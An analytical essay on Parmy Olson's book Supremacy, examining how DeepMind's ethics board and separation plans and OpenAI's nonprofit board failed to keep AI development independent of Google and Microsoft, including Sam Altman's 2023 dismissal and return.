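# Parmy Olson's Supremacy: how governance safeguards failed at DeepMind and OpenAI

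## What the book argues and what it rests on

*Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT and the Race That Will Change the World* is a work of business journalism by Parmy Olson, a London-based technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. Olson previously reported for the Wall Street Journal and Forbes and wrote *We Are Anonymous*, a book about the hacker collective. St. Martin's Press published *Supremacy* in the United States on 10 September 2024, according to Kirkus Reviews. The Bookseller reported that the book won the £30,000 Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award on 9 December 2024.

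The book follows two founders. Demis Hassabis was a junior chess champion and later a game designer and neuroscientist. He started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and sold it to Google in 2014. Sam Altman, who ran the Silicon Valley start-up programme Y Combinator, founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015 with Elon Musk and a group of researchers. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

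Both laboratories aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. AI in 2010 was narrow, so a program that played chess could not translate a letter. Olson recalled on the podcast Keen On America that scientists who spoke of AGI at the time risked ridicule. AGI still has no agreed test. In *The Race for AI Supremacy*, an interview with Justin Hendrix (2024) for Tech Policy Press, Olson said she expects that some people will one day call a system AGI and that many others will go along. This vagueness has legal consequences, because if a company promises to give up control of AGI once it exists, somebody has to decide when that has happened.

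Olson (2025) sets out her thesis in the prologue of *Dominavimas*, the licensed Lithuanian translation. She writes that both men at first believed companies such as Google and Microsoft should not fully control AI, because such companies put profit before the good of humanity. Each spent years looking for an unusual way to organise a laboratory so that it put the public interest first. But each also wanted to be the first to build advanced AI, which took money and computing power on a scale that the technology giants could best supply. In the end, both handed control to those giants. Olson compares them with Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse, who fought over how to supply electricity. Westinghouse's standard prevailed, but the real winner was General Electric.

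Olson told Hendrix that "this is really a story about control", and that she would have called the book *Governance* if anybody would buy a book with such a dull title. She describes the large companies as exerting a gravitational pull on the founders and sees no bad intent in Hassabis or Altman, though in the prologue she also blames naivety and ego. Neither man accepts this account. Near the end of the book, Olson asks Hassabis whether AGI still needs the ethics board he once sought. He answers that DeepMind has matured enough to improve billions of lives, and praises Google. Altman maintains that his principles have not changed and that OpenAI's mission depends on getting its tools to people.

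### Who can stop whom

Olson sometimes treats the founders' safeguards as one thing. In *AI’s Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, she calls the "flimsy ethical boards" that both men set up "a whitewash". But DeepMind's ethics board "never actually happened", as she said on Keen On America, while OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive and used it in November 2023. One way to distinguish such arrangements is to ask who has the legal right to stop whom.

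| Safeguard | Who can stop whom | By what legal right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Nobody can stop anybody; members can advise, protest or resign | None | The outside AI ethics board that Google cancelled in April 2019 |
| Contractual right of control | The holder of the right can stop the company that granted it, on the matters that the contract covers | The contract, which a court can enforce | The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, made when Google bought DeepMind, which was to place any AGI that DeepMind built under an ethics board |
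| Separate legal entity | The entity's own directors can refuse an outside company's demands | The entity's ownership of its technology, and its founding documents | The "global interest company", a new legal form that DeepMind's founders devised for a DeepMind partly separated from Google |
| Nonprofit control | A charity's board can overrule a business and dismiss its chief executive | The charity's voting power over the business | OpenAI |

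A contractual right has little effect unless its holder is willing to go to court. The founders were the natural people to complain at DeepMind, but by then they worked for Google and relied on it for their budget. The parties to a contract can also agree to change it, and the outsiders it was meant to protect usually have no say.

A wholly owned subsidiary is a separate legal entity with its own directors, but the parent company appoints those directors and can replace them. The subsidiary's real independence depends on who holds the votes and who owns the technology. A nonprofit board that controls a company can act faster than a party enforcing a contract, because it needs only a majority vote and no judge. But the board can't stop staff from leaving, and it may not be able to stop investors from withholding further money.

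Ordinary company law explains why the founders wanted such safeguards. Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the public has no vote even if the company promises to benefit humanity. Directors must act loyally in the company's interest, which in the United States and Britain mostly means the interest of its shareholders over time, though courts leave directors wide room to judge what that interest requires. Olson describes Google as committed to raising its shareholders' profits every year, which fits the pressure from investors better than it fits any legal duty. Still, directors who gave away control of their company's most valuable technology would have to justify it to the shareholders who elect them.

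DeepMind's founders also put a good deal of faith in a term sheet, a written outline of who will pay for and control what in a planned deal, which the two sides sign before their lawyers draft the full contract. Apart from side clauses such as confidentiality, a term sheet is not normally binding. Olson reported on Keen On America that Google signed one agreeing to fund a separated DeepMind with $15 billion over ten years. The signature is good evidence that Google took the plan seriously, but it would not normally entitle DeepMind to the money.

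### Where the information comes from

Olson explains in her note on sources that quotations introduced by a present-tense verb come from her own interviews. The interviewees she names include Hassabis, Altman and Legg. Legg describes the founders' wish to keep some control themselves if a very powerful AGI was in prospect. Many other interviewees are former employees of the two companies, some of them senior, whom she leaves unnamed because they could suffer for speaking. Much of the book's other material comes from podcasts, court filings, magazine profiles and earlier books, which she lists by chapter.

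The book relies more on Olson's own reporting for DeepMind than for OpenAI. In 2021, while at the Wall Street Journal, she was the first to report that DeepMind had tried to break away from Google, and she told Hendrix that this little-known episode was one of her reasons for writing the book. The sources she lists for the chapter on Altman's dismissal from OpenAI are mostly articles from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, Bloomberg and similar outlets. She finished writing in March 2024, so the book does not cover OpenAI's later changes of legal form.

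Some details in the chapters on DeepMind's sale and OpenAI's founding each rely on a single unnamed source. One source supplied part of the guest list for the ethics board's only known meeting, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, including the Google executives Larry Page, Sundar Pichai and Kent Walker. Another described Musk's plan to fund OpenAI with Tesla shares, and a former OpenAI employee recalled Musk likening Hassabis to Hitler. Errors about the share plan or the insult would not affect the argument about safeguards. The guest list matters more because it places Google's leaders at the meeting.

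The book's argument depends much more on the term sheet than on any of these. On Keen On America, Olson attributed it to her reporting for the book, but didn't say whether she had seen the document or heard about it from others. She also made small mistakes when speaking about these events. In the same interview, she dated Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind to 2015 and called the planned new body a "general interest corporation", although she used the word "global" when speaking to Hendrix. The book is a safer source than her interviews for dates and names.

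### What reviewers disputed

Most reviewers admired the reporting but criticized what the book leaves out. Michael Hiltzik, in *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, a review for the Los Angeles Times, complained that Olson seems "overly captivated" by AI's potential and takes until about halfway through to consider that there may be less to AI than its sellers claim. He recalled seventy years of overconfident predictions and wondered whether the current systems might fizzle out. Joshua Huminski called the book "superlative business writing" in Diplomatic Courier but found that it never asks whether generative AI is worth having.

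On Keen On America, Olson rejected Andrew Keen's criticism that she had avoided the ethical questions. She said that a whole section in the middle of the book deals with the ethics of AI, and that the last quarter is "almost like a polemic", so much so that she worried about pushing too hard. That answers Keen, but not quite Hiltzik and Huminski, who asked whether anyone should want the technology at all. Progress since 2024 has gone against Hiltzik's suspicion that AI might fizzle out, but whether AI is worth having is still open, because a powerful technology can do more harm than good. The argument about governance does not depend on the answer, because who controls AI matters whether it turns out to be good or bad.

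Other omissions bear more directly on governance. Huminski noted that Washington barely features, and Piers Cain wrote in Dialogue Review's *Supreme power* that Olson pays relatively little attention to China and other non-Western countries. Readers therefore learn much more about how founders tried to restrain their own companies than about what governments might have done instead. Andrew Hill, who organises the Financial Times prize, told Sophie Roell in *The Best Business Books of 2024* about a different objection, that rival start-ups are developing so fast that they reduce the danger of a few companies dominating AI. Olson argues that the large companies have been taking over promising start-ups through deals designed to avoid competition law. Her bibliography also lists reports that Amazon and Google were putting billions into Anthropic, one of the strongest of those rivals, so competition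 of that sort still depends on the large companies.

John Lanchester, reviewing four books on the AI boom in the London Review of Books, found *Supremacy* "essentially positive about Altman", Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* more equivocal and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* much more sceptical. Olson knows that some readers find her kind to the founders, and answers that both men were caught in a system stronger than they were. Her portrait of Altman matters to the book's argument because, if he was pursuing power from the start, Microsoft's money explains less of what happened at OpenAI.

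The widest disagreement is over talk of human extinction. Olson argues in the prologue that science-fiction scenarios of paradise or doom distract from more immediate harms, such as software that reinforces racism and the possible collapse of whole creative industries. Her examples include image generators that depict chief executives as white men and criminals as Black men. Several reviewers agree. Hiltzik writes that the entrepreneurs' warnings are "really meant to distract us" from matters such as copyright infringement. Lanchester calls the warnings both a marketing tool and a distraction. Wendy Grossman, in net.wars' *Supremacy* (2024), writes that ethicists who work on present harms have 1% or less of the funding of those who work on the safety of superintelligence.

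Hiltzik's version is a claim about motive, and it fits Musk badly. Olson said on Keen On America that Musk ended his friendship with Page over the danger of AI destroying civilisation, and co-founded OpenAI partly because of that fear. Olson's own claim is about effect, that attention to extinction takes attention away from bias. The funding gap is not evidence of this, since money for one cause need not have been taken from the other. She did tell Hendrix that the researchers who warn about bias seemed to have lost traction some months after ChatGPT appeared, but she said her own social media feed might explain that impression.

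People who take extinction seriously can answer that nobody could repair such a disaster afterwards, so the work to prevent it has to be done beforehand, and that a body strong enough to halt a dangerous system could also halt a discriminatory one. Olson's acknowledgements record a disagreement of this kind. She thanks Mike Levine for patiently explaining the thinking behind AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and says they still disagree about some of it.

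The safeguards offer some support to each side. Olson told Hendrix that Hassabis and Altman were worried about corporate control and "not about killer robots", yet fear of catastrophe helped produce at least one of their arrangements. When Altman proposed a laboratory to Musk in June 2015, he described one that would put safety first and leave its AGI in the hands of a nonprofit. To that extent, the talk of doom drew attention to corporate power. But DeepMind's agreement supports Olson's complaint. Apart from a separate condition against military use, it covered only AGI. An ethics board with every power the founders wanted would have had no authority over a biased product that fell short of AGI, and Google could have sold one without breaking its promise.

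## DeepMind's ethics board and its attempts to separate from Google

The idea of an ethics board arose because DeepMind needed a buyer. By 2013 Hassabis and Suleyman were struggling to pay AI researchers, who earned about $100,000 a year at DeepMind and could get several times as much at Google or Facebook. A former employee told Olson that the founders had to sell because rivals would otherwise have torn the company apart. Some early investors had invested partly to keep watch on the company. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy Estonian who feared that AI could wipe out humanity, pressed it to hire people to work on safety. These investors would lose that influence if a single buyer took all the shares.

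Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered $800 million for DeepMind, not counting the bonuses that founders usually get for staying on, according to a person familiar with the bid. Suleyman, who had worked with nonprofits, suggested a separate board to monitor how the buyer used DeepMind's technology. Hassabis and Legg opposed the idea at first but later agreed. Hassabis told Zuckerberg that DeepMind would sell only if such a board had a separate right to control any superintelligence the company built. Zuckerberg refused, and the talks ended. The founders also turned down Musk, who offered to pay in Tesla shares. They did not trust him with AGI.

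Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, agreed to the ethics board that Zuckerberg had refused, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $650 million, by Olson's figure. She says the founders turned down $150 million more from Facebook because it would not agree to the board. That is good evidence that they meant what they said, although Google had other attractions. Page had dreamed of building powerful AI since he started the company. Google's own research group, Google Brain, was also already improving its advertising, so DeepMind could concentrate on research.

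### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

The founders set two conditions. Google was never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, whether to control weapons or to help soldiers on the battlefield. Google's executives also had to sign the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that lawyers in London drew up. Hal Hodson first reported the agreement in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement would put any AGI under the ethics board and stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property.

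Hodson's source thought that the agreement gave DeepMind "solid legal backing", but the two sides had not settled who would sit on the ethics board, and Hassabis and Suleyman meant to choose the members themselves. It was also unclear who could enforce the agreement. DeepMind was the obvious party to sue Google, but Google, now its only shareholder, could normally replace the directors who would have to bring the case. Google could therefore have prevented the case unless the contract gave ethics board members or some other outsider their own right to go to court.

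About a year after the sale, the board held its only known meeting, at SpaceX's headquarters in California. The three founders attended, along with Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Olson's source says the others there were Page, Pichai and Walker from Google, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Peter Dayan, who had supervised Hassabis's postdoctoral research. If the list is right, six of the ten people in the room ran either DeepMind or Google. Olson does not say which attendees were board members and which were guests.

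The meeting went smoothly, but soon afterwards Google told the founders that it no longer wanted the board. It said that setting up the board would be legally impossible and that some members might have conflicts of interest, since Musk was planning to support AI projects outside DeepMind. Some members thought these reasons absurd and suspected that Google did not want to give up a profitable technology.

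The conflict of interest was real, because Musk went on to co-found OpenAI. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes the anger this caused. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in the GreaterWrong post *Book review*, that Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans at SpaceX and then used what they had heard. But a company can replace a board member who has a conflict, and the example Google gave was no reason to exclude Ord or Dayan. The legal objection is harder to judge because Olson does not report what the obstacle was, but it came late, about a year after Google had signed the contract. The members' suspicion fits these facts better than either official reason, though it is still a guess about motive.

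OpenAI's arrival also weakened the case for the board. According to *Book review*, Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers in a single team, a plan sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. One board could decide how the world used AGI if only that team could build it, but with a second laboratory, even the strictest board at DeepMind would have no control over what OpenAI built.

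In 2019, Hodson's sources said the board still existed, and one said all three founders sat on it. Olson writes that Google had abandoned it about four years earlier. Both could be right if Google stopped the meetings but nobody cancelled the contract. DeepMind was also still negotiating with Google in 2019, so people friendly to DeepMind had a reason to make its legal position sound strong. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement.

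### Three offers of independence

When Hassabis and Suleyman protested, Google executives said that DeepMind could instead become an "autonomous unit" with its own budget, accounts and board, and perhaps even outside investors. Google was preparing to reorganise itself under a parent company, Alphabet, that would own Google and several smaller businesses. Olson thinks that Google mainly wanted to lift a stagnant share price by separating its advertising business from its loss-making ventures. When Google announced the reorganisation in 2015, its life sciences business, Verily, became a separate company but DeepMind did not, and the founders had no written commitment that they could hold Google to.

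More than two years after the sale, executives proposed making DeepMind an "Alphabet company", which would report its own profits and losses. Suleyman set out to show that DeepMind could support itself. He started a division called Applied to find uses for its AI in health care, energy and robotics. Another group of about twenty researchers worked on Google's own products, improving YouTube's recommendations and ad targeting. According to a source who knew the contracts, Google agreed to pay DeepMind half of the money these improvements brought in.

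DeepMind was still far from supporting itself. Hodson reports that in 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. The founders had been trying to earn their independence by being useful to Google. But despite these losses, DeepMind's research was becoming more important to Google's business, so the executives withdrew the offer.

Google next proposed a partial separation, in which DeepMind would have its own trustees to oversee the development of superintelligence and Alphabet would keep a stake. This time Google signed the term sheet, which promised $15 billion over ten years, and Hassabis told colleagues more than once that Pichai himself had signed it. Spread evenly, that would have been $1.5 billion a year, two and a half times DeepMind's 2019 loss of roughly $600 million.

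Olson is a little careless with details. A later chapter changes the total to $16 billion. She also calls Pichai Google's head of products at this stage, though by her own dates he was already chief executive. Neither slip matters much, because the term sheet was not binding.

### The global interest company

The founders took the offer seriously enough to hire investment bankers and two London law firms. With the lawyers' help, they devised the global interest company, which was meant to be more like a United Nations agency than a business. Alphabet would get an exclusive licence to use DeepMind's inventions to improve Google's search engine. DeepMind would put most of its money and people into problems such as drug discovery, health care and climate change.

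An operating board would run the company day to day and decide by majority vote. Its nine seats would go to the three founders, to Page, Pichai and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, and to three independent commercial directors. If the founders and the Google leaders each voted as a bloc, either side would need two of the three independents to reach the required five votes. Google could not have forced a decision alone, as it could at a subsidiary it fully owned.

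Olson does not report who would have chosen the independent members, but whoever did would have had a large say in any serious dispute. If the other two groups agreed, they would have outvoted the independents six to three. So the operating board would have offered little protection against a risky decision that suited both DeepMind and Google.

A second body of six independent trustees would hold DeepMind to its social and ethical mission, and DeepMind would publish their names and decisions. The founders approached Barack Obama, a former vice-president (Olson named Al Gore when she spoke to Hendrix) and a former CIA director, and several of the candidates agreed to serve. Olson does not explain what the trustees could have done if the operating board ignored them, or who would have settled a tied vote. They would have needed a veto to have real control over AGI, because a right to publish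 objections would only have made them advisers.

In the spring of 2017 Hassabis and Suleyman took more than three hundred employees to a remote part of Scotland, where they presented the plan to separate from Google and said it would be complete by September. The staff were delighted but had to keep the plan secret, sometimes by using the code name "watermelon" or encrypted messaging apps. Some managers advised them not to discuss it on Google's email service. The separation was not complete by September, and for years afterwards managers kept promising that it was six months away.

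Employees also found a flaw in the plan. Suleyman wanted the rules for dealing with Google to be legally binding, but neither he nor the other managers could explain how that would work. Nobody could say clearly whether DeepMind could sue if Google put DeepMind's AI to military use. Managers also asked staff to draft guidelines against using the technology for bad purposes, but nobody could define which purposes were bad.

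This was a practical worry by then, because Google had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to help drones identify targets. Google declined to renew the contract after its employees protested. The founders had planned two boards in some detail but had not settled the limits on weapons they had demanded when they sold DeepMind.

Suleyman set up one smaller board while he waited. After DeepMind began working with British hospitals, he recruited eight outsiders to review its health projects four times a year. He did not make them sign confidentiality agreements, because he wanted them to be able to criticise the company in public. As a result, they often knew too little about what DeepMind was doing. Their decisions were not binding, and they complained that they had no power. Google announced its own health division in November 2018, took over DeepMind's work with hospitals and abolished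 the board.

### The end of the talks

DeepMind lost its protector in December 2019, when Page stepped down and Pichai became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google. Former employees told Olson that whenever Pichai pressed DeepMind to do more for Google, Hassabis went over Pichai's head to Page. At about the same time, Suleyman, who had pushed hardest for outside oversight, lost his management role after an outside legal investigation into complaints about his conduct, and moved to a senior post at Google in California.

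Suleyman had also changed his mind about who should control AGI. A person who knew his thinking told Olson that he had come to see six trustees as too few to hold so much power. A public company has thousands of shareholders and employees who can exert some pressure, as the protests over Project Maven had shown. His objection to the trustees is fair, because the public could not have elected or removed them. But employees had no legal right to stop the Maven contract. They succeeded because Google chose to give in, and two researchers who raised concerns about its language models later lost their jobs.

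By 2021 the founders had settled on a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities and clubs, which has members instead of shareholders. That April, Hassabis told the staff on a video call that Google had ruled out any separate legal entity. An ethics board made up only of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Hassabis presented the outcome as good news because DeepMind would keep the funding it needed to build AGI, and said the staff would get new DeepMind email addresses.

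In *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, Singh (2021) relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that Google executives would make up most of the board. Olson wrote that report herself, so she either learned more afterwards or made the claim stronger in her book. In either case, Google's executives would be judging Google's own use of the technology, and DeepMind had no way to stop Google even though those executives might stop one of its projects.

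Some staff concluded that Google had been misleading the founders all along. One former senior manager described a five-year strategy of suffocation, in which Google let DeepMind grow and become more dependent. But Google's change of leadership explains much of this history without any such strategy. Page may well have meant what he offered, but Pichai wanted more from DeepMind for Google's main business and had little reason to honour the offer.

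### How Mallaby's account compares

Mallaby had better access to Hassabis than Olson did, with more than thirty hours of conversation according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Much of Olson's account of the attempted separation comes from former employees, many of whom felt deceived. Mallaby is therefore probably the better source on what Hassabis intended, and Olson on how employees saw it.

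Olson's and Mallaby's books agree on the SpaceX meeting and the founders' wish for independence, but differ on where the money would come from. In Olson's version, it comes from Google. Accounts of Mallaby's book describe a plan to raise $5 billion in pledges from outside Google, including a possible $1 billion from Hoffman. The pledges may have been meant to supplement the term sheet or to let DeepMind do without it. At the rate in the term sheet, $5 billion would have lasted a little over three years.

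Olson writes that Hoffman urged the founders to stay with Google, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he might put $1 billion into an independent DeepMind. He warned them that their interests differed from Google's and that they should not have spent so much time on a separation Google might never approve. He also thought they could do good through a commercial company and did not need a nonprofit. He could have given up on the investment once he saw that Google would not agree to a separation.

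Accounts of Mallaby's book also mention a paper on the plan that went to Alphabet's board in 2018. Olson does not describe this step. She writes that the project went through repeated six-month delays until Google ended it. If the directors did consider the paper, the proposal got further inside Alphabet than her book suggests, and it is harder to explain why the staff waited three years to hear the result.

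### DeepMind since 2021

Competition from OpenAI soon drew DeepMind further into Google. In April 2023, Alba and Love reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Google had combined its AI research groups to avoid falling behind. Hassabis became chief executive of the merged unit, Google DeepMind, which describes itself on its website as "a single, focused team". Google Brain had always belonged to Google, so anyone who wanted to separate DeepMind from Google would now first have to divide it from Brain.

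The ban on military use has fared little better than the ethics board. In 2018, after the Maven protests, Google publicly pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge from its AI principles in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post announcing the change. The promise that he and the other founders obtained in 2014 was private and made to a company that Google now owns, so an outsider would probably have no standing to enforce it.

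## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the dismissal of Sam Altman

DeepMind's independent trustees never took office, but OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit board in charge from the start. In November 2015, a month before the launch, Altman sent Musk a plan for a Delaware nonprofit. Altman, Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever would join its board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk. Musk replied to Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better.

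A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody could demand a return from OpenAI or sell it to Google. The founders also promised to share their research, which attracted scientists who disliked working in secret on corporate products. But Sutskever privately told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, another post by OpenAI (2024).

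At the launch, OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Altman, Hoffman and others. Olson writes that little more than $130 million arrived over the next few years, a figure the news site TechCrunch worked out from tax filings. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this total, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Olson puts Musk's share at $50 million to $100 million, which is too high. The figure in Musk's later court case was $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

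Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, first planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk told them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound "hopeless", and said he would cover whatever others didn't provide. He broke that promise, but OpenAI still raised more than its founders had first planned.

OpenAI's main problem was rising costs. According to Olson, OpenAI spent about $30 million on salaries and computing in 2017, while DeepMind spent more than $440 million. That July, Sutskever told Musk that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected donors to give.

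### Musk's departure

Olson's account of Musk's exit has its dates in the wrong order. She writes that Musk proposed to take control of OpenAI and merge it with his car company, Tesla, and she quotes an email of December 2018 as part of that bid. Altman and his colleagues refuse, and Musk then leaves in February 2018. The emails that OpenAI published give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
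| Summer 2017 | Musk and the other founders agree that OpenAI needs a for-profit company |
| September 2017 | Musk asks for most of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever object, and Musk ends the talks |
| January and early February 2018 | Musk says OpenAI is certain to fail against Google and suggests attaching it to Tesla |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves the board |
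| December 2018 | Musk writes that OpenAI needs "billions per year immediately or forget it" |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company |

So Musk had left OpenAI ten months before he sent the email that Olson presents as a takeover bid. The correction also affects her explanation that Altman turned to investors because he had lost his main donor. In July 2017, Brockman was already proposing that OpenAI become a for-profit business at the end of the year. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Musk's departure made money tighter, but OpenAI's leaders wanted investors mainly because they meant to compete with Google.

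Brockman and Sutskever explained their refusal in a joint email in September 2017. They feared that Musk's terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They warned against buying a chip company through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to its shareholders didn't match OpenAI's mission. The same objection would apply to Microsoft two years later. They also asked why Altman cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motive.

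OpenAI was a defendant when it chose which emails to publish. Musk filed extracts from Brockman's private journal, which OpenAI says he took out of context. Each side's selection is weak evidence of the other's motives, but the dates on the emails are reliable enough to correct the book.

### The capped-profit company

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter in which it declared a duty to humanity and promised not to help anyone concentrate power. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but gave no test for deciding when such systems existed. It also said OpenAI would need a great deal of money.

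The new structure followed in March 2019. The nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., stayed at the top and controlled a new partnership, OpenAI LP, which employed the researchers. Investors and employees held stakes in the partnership, which gave them a claim on its profits but no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. The directors owed their duty to the charity's mission, and according to OpenAI's announcement, only a minority of them could hold a stake at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote where the mission might conflict with investors' interests. According to a 2022 draft reply to Musk, which OpenAI also published, the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

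Investors had to accept a limit on their returns, with anything above it going to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times the original stake. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get nothing unless the stake grew beyond that. If it grew to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get $500 million.

The limit on investors' returns would have made no difference unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history. Altman told Olson that later investors accepted much lower limits, but she writes that the company did not say when the limit would fall or by how much. The limit governed only who got the money, so any restraint on what OpenAI built or released had to come from the board.

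Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019. (Olson says June, though she also counts four months from March, which gives July.) The investment combined cash and credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. In return, Microsoft got a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its cloud business, but no seat on the board. The licence did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. On paper, this allowed a few unpaid directors to deny Microsoft access to what might be OpenAI's most valuable technology.

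Brockman argued that licensing early technology would fund OpenAI without the distraction of selling products. Olson replies that a licence to Microsoft amounts to a sale to one very large customer. She is right about the commercial pressure, and some staff shared her concern. Dario Amodei, who led much of the work on language models, told colleagues that OpenAI could not build AI for humanity while supplying a company that wanted to maximise its profits. He left with his sister Daniela and about a dozen others to found Anthropic. But the deal left the board's legal authority intact, and the board used it to dismiss Altman four years later.

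### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, whose board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a robotics entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

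The board had six members, so dismissing Altman required four votes. Altman and Brockman would not vote for it, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote. Hoffman and two other directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them. With nine members, it would have needed five votes.

On Friday 17 November the four directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. Minutes later he lost access to his computer. The board said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but asked him to stay at the company. He and three senior researchers resigned.

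Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated. According to Olson, Microsoft threatened to withhold its cloud credits, which made up most of its $13 billion investment and had only been partly delivered. The board refused to reinstate Altman and hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. On Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, and that any OpenAI employee could join them.

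That day nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Olson calls the threat a bluff, because hardly anyone at OpenAI wanted to work for Microsoft. She thinks money mattered more than loyalty. The employees were weeks away from selling shares to an investor at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would have made many of them rich.

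Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined. (Olson describes the two as co-chairs.) Microsoft got a nonvoting observer on the board. Altman had to give up his own board seat and accept an investigation.

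Olson concludes that the board could not really dismiss Altman, whatever he had said in public, but it did dismiss him. Four votes were enough, and no investor had the legal right to overturn them. Altman came back because the directors themselves agreed to it. They had no way to keep the company running once its staff and Microsoft had sided with him.

The directors' only other choice was to let OpenAI collapse. When executives warned that this would happen, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. Her answer shocked them, though it was a reasonable reading of a charter that put humanity ahead of the company. But if OpenAI had collapsed, its research would have continued at Microsoft, whose directors answer to its shareholders. Microsoft already had copies of the source code for OpenAI's main systems and broad rights to its intellectual property, and it was offering to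 hire the staff.

### Why the directors acted

Olson describes how the directors slowly lost trust in Altman. They felt they had to check almost everything he told them, and worried that his outside projects might exploit OpenAI's technology. Sutskever thought the company was commercialising its work too fast. Altman had also tried to remove Toner after she co-wrote a paper criticising the rushed release of ChatGPT and praising Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot.

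But Olson goes further and argues that effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, led four directors to dismiss a popular chief executive. This explanation is weak because, although she shows that Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement, they could not have dismissed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo.

Evidence that appeared after Olson finished writing supports the first explanation. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but too quickly and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined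 the board the day the summary was published. OpenAI never published the full report, and the board that commissioned it had been formed as part of his return.

On the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024, Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. If she is right, WilmerHale drew too sharp a line between trust and safety, because a board cannot oversee safety procedures if it can't believe what its chief executive says about them, even if no particular product has alarmed it. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that month that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Taylor and Summers rejected their account, citing the WilmerHale review.

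In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he had relied on second-hand accounts. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly to Altman, which makes the unfilled board seats look important. He also said that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic in the days after the dismissal, so the directors considered a future for OpenAI without Altman, though they had not prepared for one.

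### The 2025 restructuring

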